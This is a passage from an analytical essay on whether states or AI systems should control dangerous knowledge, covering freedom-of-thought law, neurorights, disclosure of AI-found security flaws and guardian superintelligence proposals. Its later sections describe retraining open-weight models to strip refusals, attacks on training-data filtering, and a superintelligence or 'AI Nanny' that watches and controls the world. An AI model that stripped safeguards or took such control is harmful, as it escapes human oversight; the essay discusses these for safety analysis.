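The United States and China, which would run that treaty, have each ratified only one of the two covenants. The United States has ratified the one on civil and political rights, and China has ratified the one that covers science. The committees' interpretations influence lawyers but do not bind governments, and no world court enforces them.

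### What the right to freedom of thought includes

Courts have rarely applied the right to freedom of thought, so its contents are unsettled. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first comprehensive attempt within the UN to set them out in *Freedom of thought* (2021). He found that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had scientists in mind as well as believers, and he identified three widely discussed protections.

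A state may not force people to reveal their thoughts. Taken literally, this rule would stop courts from questioning witnesses, which they do in every legal system. A more workable reading is that officials may ask people what they saw or did but may not force them to reveal ideas they have kept to themselves. In an interview under an AI treaty, officials could ask a researcher where she works and what experiments she has run. Requiring her to describe new training methods she had thought of would be much harder to justify.

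A state may not punish people for their thoughts, including fantasies and intentions they have not acted on. Shaheed adds that a state can violate this rule even if it is wrong about what the person was thinking. The born-secret doctrine probably complies with the rule, since it punishes physicists for disclosing a calculation rather than for making one. Some counterterrorism laws come closer to violating it by punishing people for what they read. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, for example, someone can go to prison for viewing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, although a reasonable excuse, such as academic research, is a defense.

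A state also may not alter people's thoughts by coercion, by changing their brains without consent or by manipulation. Ordinary persuasion is allowed. To distinguish persuasion from manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, how unequal the two sides were in power and whether harm resulted. A chatbot that openly refuses to discuss a virus leaves its user free to look elsewhere. A government that had the chatbot quietly steer scientists away from a line of research would fail on both consent and concealment.

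Some lawyers argue that states also have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely, such as access to information. Others warn that a state could use this duty as an excuse to control what people read.

### From an idea to an experiment

| Activity | Main protection | What a state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken idea | Freedom of thought | Nothing |
| Private notebook | Privacy; some lawyers say thought | Search it if the law allows and the search is proportionate |
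| Chat with an AI system | Privacy and expression; some lawyers say thought | The same |
| Seminar | Expression, assembly and freedom of research | Restrict it where necessary, for example for national security |
| Paper | Expression, and a scientist's right in principle to publish | The same |
| Experiment | Freedom of research | Regulate its safety; banning a whole subject needs much stronger reasons |

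Monitoring is most likely to stop a dangerous idea before it has spread, but that is also when the law protects the idea most strongly.

Searching everyone's messages can be legal. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards, which Britain's system had lacked. But in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the same court ruled that Russia could not make a messaging company decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats if doing so would weaken encryption for all its users. Both judgments concerned privacy and expression, so the judges weighed the benefits of surveillance against its harms. They could not have done this if they had treated the messages as thought, because freedom of thought is an absolute right.

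### Is a notebook part of the mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that thinking can extend beyond the skull. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

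Some lawyers want to extend the absolute protection of thought to diaries, search histories and phone contents on similar grounds. Shaheed reports evidence that people with dementia use phones and social media to remember things rather than to communicate. The argument applies to scientists too, since few people could work out a long proof without writing it down.

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court upheld a law against possessing child sexual abuse material but made an exception for stories and drawings that someone had created alone and kept for private use. The judges observed that people often work out what they think only by expressing it. They still treated this private material as expression, not as thought that no danger could override, and weighed its value against the risk to children.

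Shaheed doubts that absolute protection should extend this far, partly because of its effect on the justice system. If notes counted as thought, no judge could let the police read the laboratory notebooks of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, even after an attack. Governments would be unlikely to accept that and would probably start making exceptions to the right itself, which would also weaken the protection of unspoken thoughts.

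Conversations with AI systems are harder to classify than notebooks. Many people use a chatbot to think aloud, but the chatbot also supplies ideas, and a company normally holds a copy. A law could protect both chats and notebooks more than ordinary business records while still allowing some searches. For example, it could require police to show a judge that they suspect a particular person, which would rule out scanning everyone's conversations for ideas.

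### The movement for neurorights

Lawmakers have paid more attention to machines that record the brain than to chatbots. In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights to deal with such machines:

- cognitive liberty, the freedom to use or refuse technology that affects the mind
- mental privacy
- mental integrity, or protection from harmful interference with the brain
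- psychological continuity, or protection from changes to a person's sense of identity

Later that year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and others argued in *Nature* that companies should keep brain data private unless people choose to share it. Advocates now call such protections neurorights.

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. He sued because the company kept his data and could use it for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data, holding that research required his specific consent. It also told health and customs officials to examine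 the product.

Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Solove (2026) points out in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that most such state laws just add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data. He thinks protecting neural data is not enough. These laws also mainly regulate companies, so they do little to restrain police or intelligence agencies.

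UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding, but it covers more than the American laws do. It applies to eye movements, heart rate and other signals that can reveal a mental state without recording the brain. According to a guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, governments should prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". That wording is weaker than Article 18 because it seems to allow surveillance authorized by law.

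In October 2026 the UN Secretary-General went further, calling for a ban on coercive and abusive uses of neurotechnology. He warned in his report that courts might one day accept recordings from a gaming headset as evidence against its owner, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). California was also considering new rules that summer, including for employers. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that devices can already estimate when workers are likely to be productive or need a break.

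Neuroscientists worry that badly written laws could block their work. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues that lawmakers should regulate what people do with brain data, so that basic research can continue. The same reasoning would favor punishing the misuse of dangerous knowledge over restricting the knowledge itself, although punishment comes too late if the misuse is catastrophic.

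### What can machines read?

Brain decoders can recover some language from people who cooperate. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas had volunteers listen to 16 hours of stories in an MRI scanner and trained a program on the recordings of their brain activity. It could then produce a rough paraphrase of a new story the person heard or silently imagined. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and volunteers could defeat it by counting or thinking of animals. By 2025 Tang and Huth had cut the training for a new person to about an hour, but that person still had to lie motionless and pay attention.

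Electrodes inside the brain are more accurate. In 2025, researchers at Stanford reported decoding sentences that paralyzed volunteers had only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent of the words correct. The system also picked up numbers that volunteers were counting silently, although nobody had told them to count in words. The researchers added a mental password so that the system would not decode thoughts its user wanted to keep private. To use this method on the public, a government would have to implant electrodes in everyone's brain.

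Some results have proved unreliable. Shaheed cited a study that reported 91 per cent accuracy at identifying people with suicidal thoughts. The study compared only 17 such people with 17 others. The journal retracted it in 2023, after critics showed that the researchers had used the same people to choose the features that worked best and to test how accurate they were.

Lie detection is also unreliable, especially for screening. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Brain scans have done well in some laboratory tests, but people can learn to fool them. In a small 2011 experiment, accuracy fell from 100 to 33 per cent when volunteers secretly made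 tiny movements with their fingers and toes.

A court in India nevertheless accepted a brain-recording test as evidence in a murder case in 2008 and sentenced the defendant to life in prison. Two years later India's Supreme Court ruled that nobody may be forced to take such a test.

Other tests look for signs that a person recognizes something, such as a murder weapon. They would be a poor way to find someone with a dangerous idea, because the examiner would already have to know the idea and show it to the suspect. An innocent specialist might recognize much of it, and one who didn't would learn it from the test.

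### Are new rights needed?

Critics of neurorights say existing law already covers the problem. Article 18 protects thoughts no matter how someone tries to read them, and Article 17 protects privacy. They also find some of the proposed rights too vague to apply. Every conversation changes the brain a little, so a court would struggle to say which changes violated a right to mental integrity or psychological continuity. A long list of overlapping rights might also make each seem less important.

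Supporters reply that a right protects no one if it is never used. Shaheed quotes a description of freedom of thought as "the only human right without any real application". The Human Rights Committee has twice declined to consider freedom of thought after finding that a state had violated freedom of expression. With a specific rule, companies and judges know what to do before a dispute arises.

The Emotiv case gives each side some support. Chile's amendment led the court to take brain data seriously, but the judges also relied on ordinary privacy and consent, and a good data protection law might have produced the same result. The critics are probably correct that the world doesn't need a new absolute right. Detailed rules about brain data are still useful, particularly rules for employers and the police.

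Neurorights offer little protection against the likely forms of knowledge control, because a government that wants to know what its scientists are thinking can read their messages much more easily than their brains.

### Mill and the dangerous recipe

Legal protection of thought can't settle whether the state *ought* to be barred from interfering with it. In the classic argument for free discussion, *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that a silenced opinion may be true, or partly true, and that a censor who is sure it is false assumes he can't be wrong. Even if the opinion is false, Mill argued, people who never hear the correct view challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. He also thought freedom to publish was almost as important as freedom of thought and practically inseparable from it.

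His argument applies better to Lysenko's opponents than to someone with a recipe for a weapon. A censor who hides a working recipe agrees that it is true, and the public doesn't need the details to debate weapons policy. But the censor can be wrong about the danger, as the physicists of the 1930s and the biosecurity advisers of 2012 show. Secrecy prevents open criticism, which is one of the best ways to find such mistakes.

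Mill accepted limits on speech. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the police stop someone from saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A paper on a deadly virus falls between these two cases, because it incites nobody but a murderer may read it years later.

He also considered poisons, which people can use for good or ill. He opposed a ban, and also opposed always requiring a doctor's certificate, which would make poisons expensive or impossible to get for honest purposes. Instead he wanted sellers to record the buyer's name, the amount and the stated purpose. This leaves everyone free to buy and helps the police afterwards. It resembles DNA companies' customer checks, but it offers much less protection against a weapon that could kill millions before anyone looked at the records.

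### The comparison with torture

Freedom from torture is another right that states may not suspend in an emergency. In 2002 a law student in Frankfurt, Magnus Gäfgen, kidnapped an 11-year-old boy. After his arrest, a senior police officer ordered a subordinate to threaten him with severe pain unless he revealed where the boy was. Gäfgen told them, but he had already killed the child. A German court convicted both officers and imposed only suspended fines. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, which even the need to save a life could not justify.

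The German court kept the rule absolute but was lenient to the people who broke it. Defenders say this approach makes officers think hard before acting and gives no police force permission to plan for torture. Critics call it dishonest because it condemns people for doing what many of the judges might have done themselves.

If a mind scan could reveal where a terrorist had left a virus, people might die because the state was not allowed to use it. A painless, reliable scan would avoid the suffering that is the main objection to torture. People who still object to such a scan must believe that the state may not search a person's mind, even harmlessly, and that belief is easier to hold while no such scanner exists.

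### Can a large enough catastrophe override any right?

Many philosophers think that ordinary benefits cannot justify violating a right, but that preventing a sufficiently terrible disaster can. This view is called threshold deontology, and the legal philosopher Michael S. Moore defended it in 1989. Robert Nozick, who otherwise defended very strong rights, left open whether they may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Letting millions of people die to keep one person's thoughts private seems perverse to these writers.

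Critics ask where the threshold lies. If a state may violate a right when doing so would save 1,000 lives but not 999, that one extra life seems to matter far too much. Defenders answer that many reasonable boundaries are vague, and that nobody needs an exact number to see that preventing a billion deaths would justify the violation.

Uncertain danger is a more serious problem. Suppose a state may violate someone's right if doing so would save 1,000 lives on average. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is undeterrable. If easy nukes let each of them kill 1.2 billion people, enough to meet his definition of devastation, a randomly chosen person would threaten 1,200 lives on average. Under this rule, the state could then interrogate everyone on Earth. A one-in-8,000 chance of human extinction would meet even a threshold of a million lives.

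If a tiny chance of an enormous disaster counts in full, the exception has no limit, because someone could justify any violation of freedom of thought by inventing a large enough disaster. The officials who want more power would usually be the ones estimating the danger, and they could keep their evidence secret, as the NSA did when it asked mathematicians not to publish.

Someone who thinks a large enough danger can override freedom of thought could also require that the danger be probable and close, that evidence point to a particular person, and that nothing milder would work. A kidnapper who has hidden a bomb might meet these conditions, but a researcher with a worrying idea almost never would, because even specialists can seldom predict which ideas will work, let alone which will cause a disaster. In practice, this stricter view would protect thought from knowledge control nearly as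 well as an absolute right does.

Freedom of thought is also easier to respect than most rights, because an idea can't hurt anyone until the person who has it writes, speaks or acts. Bostrom's fictional Szilard is the hardest case, since nobody can be certain he will keep quiet. Even if the right were absolute, the government could ask for his help, forbid him to publish and get a warrant to monitor his letters. It could not imprison him for what he knows or, if the technology existed, erase his memory. Those measures might prevent a leak, but they wouldn't stop another physicist from having the same idea.

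## Can the danger be met while ideas stay free?

If another physicist will have the same idea anyway, a government might do better to prepare for the danger than to keep the idea secret. It can guard the other things an attacker needs, speed up work on defenses, or make sure defenders learn about the danger in time to act. These approaches leave people free to think and mostly free to publish, but some of them would fail if the idea were all that an attacker lacked.

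### Guarding the last physical step

Someone who has read a virus's genome still has to get the DNA, and someone with a new training method may still need thousands of chips. Companies that screen DNA orders and governments that license large computing clusters can stop these people without monitoring what anyone reads or writes. Screening and licensing have to cover every supplier, because an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't check.

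Guarding the physical step stops working once people can do that step at home. For DNA, that would happen if benchtop machines without built-in screening became common. For AI, it would happen if better methods let a few chips do the work of a data center, which Scher and colleagues fear could take only a few years. Where an idea is the only bottleneck, there is no physical step to guard. Until then, guarding the physical step gives other people time to build defenses.

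### Building defenses first

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*, that the order in which technologies arrive matters as much as whether they arrive. They recommended that funders and governments delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it, a basic idea Bostrom had suggested twenty years earlier. Technologies that reduce risk include safety features for a risky technology, defenses against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less danger, such as solar power in place of coal.

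Speeding up defenses takes much less foresight than censorship, because a funder only has to find some useful projects, while a censor has to find nearly every dangerous paper. A funder's mistake usually wastes no more than a grant. But some defensive research also helps attackers. For example, a cheaper way to manufacture vaccines might also make it cheaper to grow a virus.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and cofounder of SecureBio, set out the most detailed program of this kind for pandemics in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He worries that thousands of people will soon be able to release a new pandemic virus, perhaps several at once, and that vaccines would arrive too late. He wants laboratories to detect outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as sewage and looking for any sequence that is spreading exponentially. This could reveal an unknown virus, including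 one that spreads for months before it makes people ill. For defense, he wants very good respirators for essential workers and lamps that kill airborne microbes with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than the usual germicidal kind.

These defenses work against viruses in general, so nobody has to recognize the dangerous idea in advance. How much they help depends on how widely people use them. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The outbreak shrinks only if the defenses prevent more than two thirds of those infections. If lamps and respirators stop 90 per cent of infections where they are used, but are used in only 70 per cent of the places where infections happen, they prevent 63 per cent of all infections. Each case then causes 1.11 more, and the outbreak keeps growing, though slowly. If they are used in 75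 per cent of those places, each case causes 0.98 more and the outbreak dies out.

In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber by about 98 per cent. That is encouraging, but people also infect one another at close range and in homes without lamps. Esvelt's program combines defenses with a "delay" part, which includes an international ban on experiments to find out which viruses could cause a pandemic. The ban is a form of knowledge control, and he wants it partly to gain time for the defenses.

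Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, extended the approach to other fields in 2023 under the name "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants faster progress on clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read. He prefers defenses that work without a central authority deciding who is dangerous, since that authority could itself become a threat. He is less confident that such defenses would be enough against superintelligence. In early 2025 he suggested that, if stronger measures proved necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, which would again mean controlling hardware.

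### When does publishing help defenders?

Defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about, but publishing it also informs attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes what determines which side gains more. Publishing does less harm if attackers would have discovered the idea anyway, and more good if an adequate defense is possible. The outcome also depends on which side can better understand and use the paper, how many people will work on a defense, and how hard it is to get that defense to everyone who needs it.

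The answers differ a lot between fields:

| | Software flaw | Dangerous virus | AI training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since anyone can search the same code | Less often, if finding it takes difficult experiments | Often, if many developers want the same improvement |
| Can anyone fix the weakness? | Usually, by changing the code | Sometimes, with a vaccine or cleaner air | There may be no particular weakness to fix |
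| How quickly can the fix reach people? | Within days for many, never for some | Months or years | Unknown |

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed too many of their ideas about publishing from computer security, where openness often favors defenders. A better training method makes whoever uses it more capable and exposes no flaw to fix, so a careful company that reads about it can't release an update that protects the world from a careless one. Some AI research does fit the security model. For example, a paper on how to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules shows the chatbot's maker what to fix.

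### HAWK falls before anyone uses it

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

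The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this version was only a practice target and the two versions meant for real use were still impractical to break. But those two versions were much weaker than their designers had thought.

Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, because making the keys long enough to be safe would have made the scheme too inefficient to compete. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so withdrawing it solved the problem completely.

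Keeping the attack secret would probably not have worked for long. The researchers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a hidden symmetry would make such an attack possible, and Claude found the symmetry. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later that week. Knowing that an attack existed may have helped that person. Even so, secrecy might have left the designers promoting a scheme that a rival could break.

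Openness also helped to correct a mistake. On 25 June another team published what looked like an even more powerful attack on HAWK, but warned that it had not tested its assumptions. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen used AI to implement the attack and found that one assumption failed. He published the problem ten days later, as he recounts in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026). If the team's paper had gone only to a secret committee, the error might have taken longer to find.

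A flaw in a cipher already in use would be much harder to handle. Replacing the cipher everywhere could take years, and spies who had recorded messages could decrypt them no matter what anyone did afterwards. Anthropic says that researchers, governments and companies need to decide in advance how to respond.

### PHP leaks before the repair is ready

Around 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an audit had found one of them in 2024. Nobody knew how to use it to run an attacker's code, and every possible fix risked breaking something else, so the work kept stalling. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif, which had been examining PHP with AI tools, reported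 that the flaws were exploitable. Two other security companies and OpenAI also found them.

The developers then kept the details quiet for ten weeks. They needed the time because most people don't get PHP directly from them. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that a fix has to pass through the organizations that package PHP for different operating systems. Firewall companies also used the time to prepare rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update.

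The secret held until the last few days. Rumors spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack. The developers moved the release a day earlier, to 21 October. That morning Chainguard, a company given the repair in advance, published it more than six hours early. An attacker can compare repaired software with the old version to find the flaw, and Volker Dusch, who worked on the repair, said this had become much faster. Hundreds of sites went offline as a precaution.

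Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified acting early. An early release would mostly have helped defenders if attackers already had a working method, but otherwise it gave attackers a head start on everyone still waiting. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts from 17 October, but the PHP Foundation examined several of the supposed attack programs circulating and found none that worked. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) concludes that the reports do not hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

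*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the mass break-ins many people feared were largely averted. Ten weeks of quiet preparation may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people thought. The danger also continued after the repair. Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive it, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers had to correct an incomplete part of it in November.

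Both cases support keeping a flaw secret for a short, fixed period while telling the people who can repair it. This is a much milder form of knowledge control than a born-secret rule, but it works only if there is something to repair. Keeping a new way to train AI secret for ten weeks would delay its spread but would not produce a patch. AI is also making secrecy harder to keep, since several teams can now find the same flaw in one summer.

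Saarinen argues that security will improve as people use AI to find and remove bugs, because AI can't find bugs that aren't there. He wants powerful models for mathematics and cryptography to be open to everyone, and compares restrictions on them to the American government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. He is probably right about any single program that people maintain, but this is less clear for the half of PHP systems that nobody may ever update.

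### The case for open inquiry

Some people object to knowledge control on principle and think it would make the world less safe. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. People can't prevent a disaster they can't foresee, so their best protection is to be good at solving problems, which requires wealth, science and open criticism. He also thinks open societies have an advantage over their enemies because they learn faster. On this view, a society that restricts inquiry to avoid a known danger becomes less able to deal with unforeseen ones.

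Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's urn. He points out that some inventions make others less dangerous, so a ball's color depends on what people have already drawn. A cheap and effective vaccine, for example, could turn a black ball gray. If every black ball has at least one such antidote, he argues, people should draw quickly and many at a time, because that shortens the time they face the danger without the cure.

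An example with invented numbers shows where this works. Suppose a weapon will be discovered in year 10 and a defense in year 16. If all research went twice as fast, the discoveries would come in years 5 and 8, only three years apart. But if manufacturing and distributing the defense takes four years regardless of the speed of research, the world is exposed for seven years instead of ten, and the danger begins five years sooner. If only defensive research went twice as fast, everyone would have the defense by year 12, after two years of exposure. The example supports Sandbrink and colleagues more than it supports speeding up all research.

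Tabarrok doubts that governments could steer research so precisely. They keep farm subsidies that economists have criticized for generations, because small groups benefit from them. Restrictions also affect law-abiding people most. If the United Nations banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, while a state that wanted a bomb might not.

He also thinks that a world government able to watch everyone would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out the worst mass killings in history. Such a government would have reasons to suppress any invention that threatened its power and to develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. The Soviet Union, for example, censored its biologists while building Biopreparat. This is a powerful objection to the panopticon, though Bostrom raises some of the same dangers himself. The objection is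 much weaker against narrow limits on funding.

### Attacks with no affordable defense

The main weakness in the case for open inquiry is its assumption that every danger has an affordable antidote that will be ready in time. Deutsch may be right that enough knowledge could solve any problem the laws of physics allow us to solve, but people may not find a defense against a weapon before somebody uses it.

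Defenses have worked against some dangers but not others. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, but more than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, no country can reliably stop a large attack by nuclear missiles. Nuclear states rely mainly on the threat of retaliation, which would not deter the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Tabarrok suggests that people could survive easy nukes by living far apart in stronger buildings. That might save many lives, but it would mean abandoning most cities, and a determined attacker could reach the survivors one town at a time.

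An attacker also chooses when and where to strike, while a defense may have to work everywhere, all the time. Such a defense may be affordable for pandemics, because the same clean air and respirators would help against many different viruses. Superintelligence is harder to defend against. Secure software and clean air would block some of the ways it could do harm, but a system much more capable than people might find others that nobody had thought to defend against. If one idea were enough to build superintelligence on a few chips, its makers could finish before anyone outside knew they needed to defend against it.

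## Could a guardian superintelligence be the only holder of dangerous knowledge?

If no defense could be ready in time, someone or something would have to stop the makers of a dangerous superintelligence before they finished. Several writers have suggested a guardian AI, a superintelligence that would prevent catastrophes and leave other matters to people. It could read everyone's research and keep the dangerous parts to itself, so that no government or scientist would have to know them.

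### Sysop, Nanny and singleton

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), who cofounded the institute now called MIRI, imagined a guardian superintelligence as "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator". He worried that if many superintelligences each ruled a territory, one would eventually attack the rest, and another might torture its inhabitants behind defenses that nobody could break. The Sysop would prevent both by controlling matter. People could do anything with their own property, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, for example, would get an "illegal operation" error.

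The Sysop would control what people do rather than what they know. Brian Atkins, a colleague at the institute, wrote on a mailing list that people could still handle dangerous technologies, and that the Sysop would stop only their use against others (*Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, 2001). Yudkowsky predicted that a benevolent superintelligence would choose this role, and he did not want to program an AI to take it. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), he added that the superintelligence would give the role up if the arrangement failed. Late that year, tired of the argument, he told the list to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked".

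The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted something more modest and temporary. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine connected to worldwide surveillance systems and controlling a huge number of robots. It would prevent any technology that threatened its goals, which include ending disease and scarcity. It would hardly change its own goals or intelligence, and within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. His journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

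Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines the broader idea of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. The machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable.

| | May know | Watches | Forbids | Reveals |
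|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Anything | All the matter people use | Acts that violate other people's rights | An error when it blocks an act |
| AI Nanny | Anything | The world, online and offline | Technologies that threaten its goals | Whatever it chooses |
| Machine singleton | Depends on its design | Enough to detect threats to its rule | Those threats, and whatever else its rules cover | Perhaps not even its presence |

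All three descriptions focus on what the guardian would prevent and don't specify when it would have to explain itself. Goertzel's comes closest to including a safeguard, since his Nanny must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But it could apply that test by predicting people's opinions, without telling them anything.

### Why give the knowledge to a machine?

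A guardian could read a new training method, block it and tell nobody. Human reviewers might leak what they learned, and MIRI's draft treaty would share it with two governments.

A guardian could also use the knowledge it hid. If it discovered how to make an unusually dangerous virus, it could design a vaccine and give factories only the vaccine's instructions. Part of the secret would still get out, because specialists would learn something about the virus from the vaccine. Bostrom adds that a singleton could end arms races, which would include the race to superintelligence.

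### A list that nobody can read

A DNA-screening system called SecureDNA already does a small part of this job. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Its designers, who include Kevin Esvelt and two of the inventors of RSA, Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, wanted to conceal both the list of hazards, which could guide an attacker, and customers' orders, which may be trade secrets.

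1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces.
2. Separate computers, called keyservers, help to scramble each piece with a secret key, but they never see the piece itself.
3. A database compares the scrambled pieces with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way.
4. The database accepts, flags or denies the order, and signs a dated record of the check.

Baum and colleagues designed the system so that nobody needs to know the whole list. A biologist who discovered a new threat could add it without revealing it to the operators or other contributors. But when they wrote, the database held only publicly known hazards, so this feature was still unused.

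The system was tested on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, each closely related to a listed hazard. Scientists with permission to work on a hazard can attach a digital pass from their biosafety officer to their orders.

SecureDNA can do all this because it only checks for matches to listed sequences and the variants its designers predicted. Baum and colleagues expect it to become gradually less effective as new proteins are invented. A guardian that screened ideas, by contrast, would have to understand what it read.

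### Models that refuse and models that never learned

Many chatbots can explain hazardous biology but are trained to refuse. If a model's weights are public, anyone can train it to stop refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect biology words, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program restored harmless documents that the word list had excluded from the final stage. Filtering increased computation by less than 1 per cent.

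The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge. On questions about risky biology, they did no better than chance in the harder of two test formats. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. Other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker who trained for longer might do better.

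The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, and did well when a test question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Teaching the models false biology didn't help, and often improved their scores.

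The Chinese company Moonshot has tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts in the three-trillion-parameter class. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its failure rate doubled, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what a hacker needs. Filtering therefore looks more promising for specific facts, such as details of a virus, than for skills that come with general ability.

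O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous material in a separate database, which its model could access only when helping trusted users. That would be easier to control than a guardian, because the public model would lack the hazardous knowledge and the database could not act on its own.

### Someone has to know first

A guardian superintelligence could not be the only holder of the knowledge needed to build a superintelligence, because its builders would have that knowledge too, and so might anyone who stole it from them. The guardian could be the sole holder only of things that nobody else had discovered yet.

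It would also have to be safe. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier, because nobody would have to keep its goals stable while it made itself vastly more intelligent. That would remove one hard problem, but a mistake in the Nanny's original goals could be disastrous even if they never changed, because Goertzel's "mildly superhuman" machine might be as far above people as people are above apes, and it would control the world's robots.

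### The search for dangers

A guardian would have to explore dangerous ideas to recognize them. Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, warned that while doing so it could stumble on a threat it couldn't handle, after its restrictions had kept people from spreading out and experimenting in ways that might have saved some of them.

He also expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. Similarly, computer scientists have proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. A guardian would have to either forbid whatever it couldn't clear or accept some risk.

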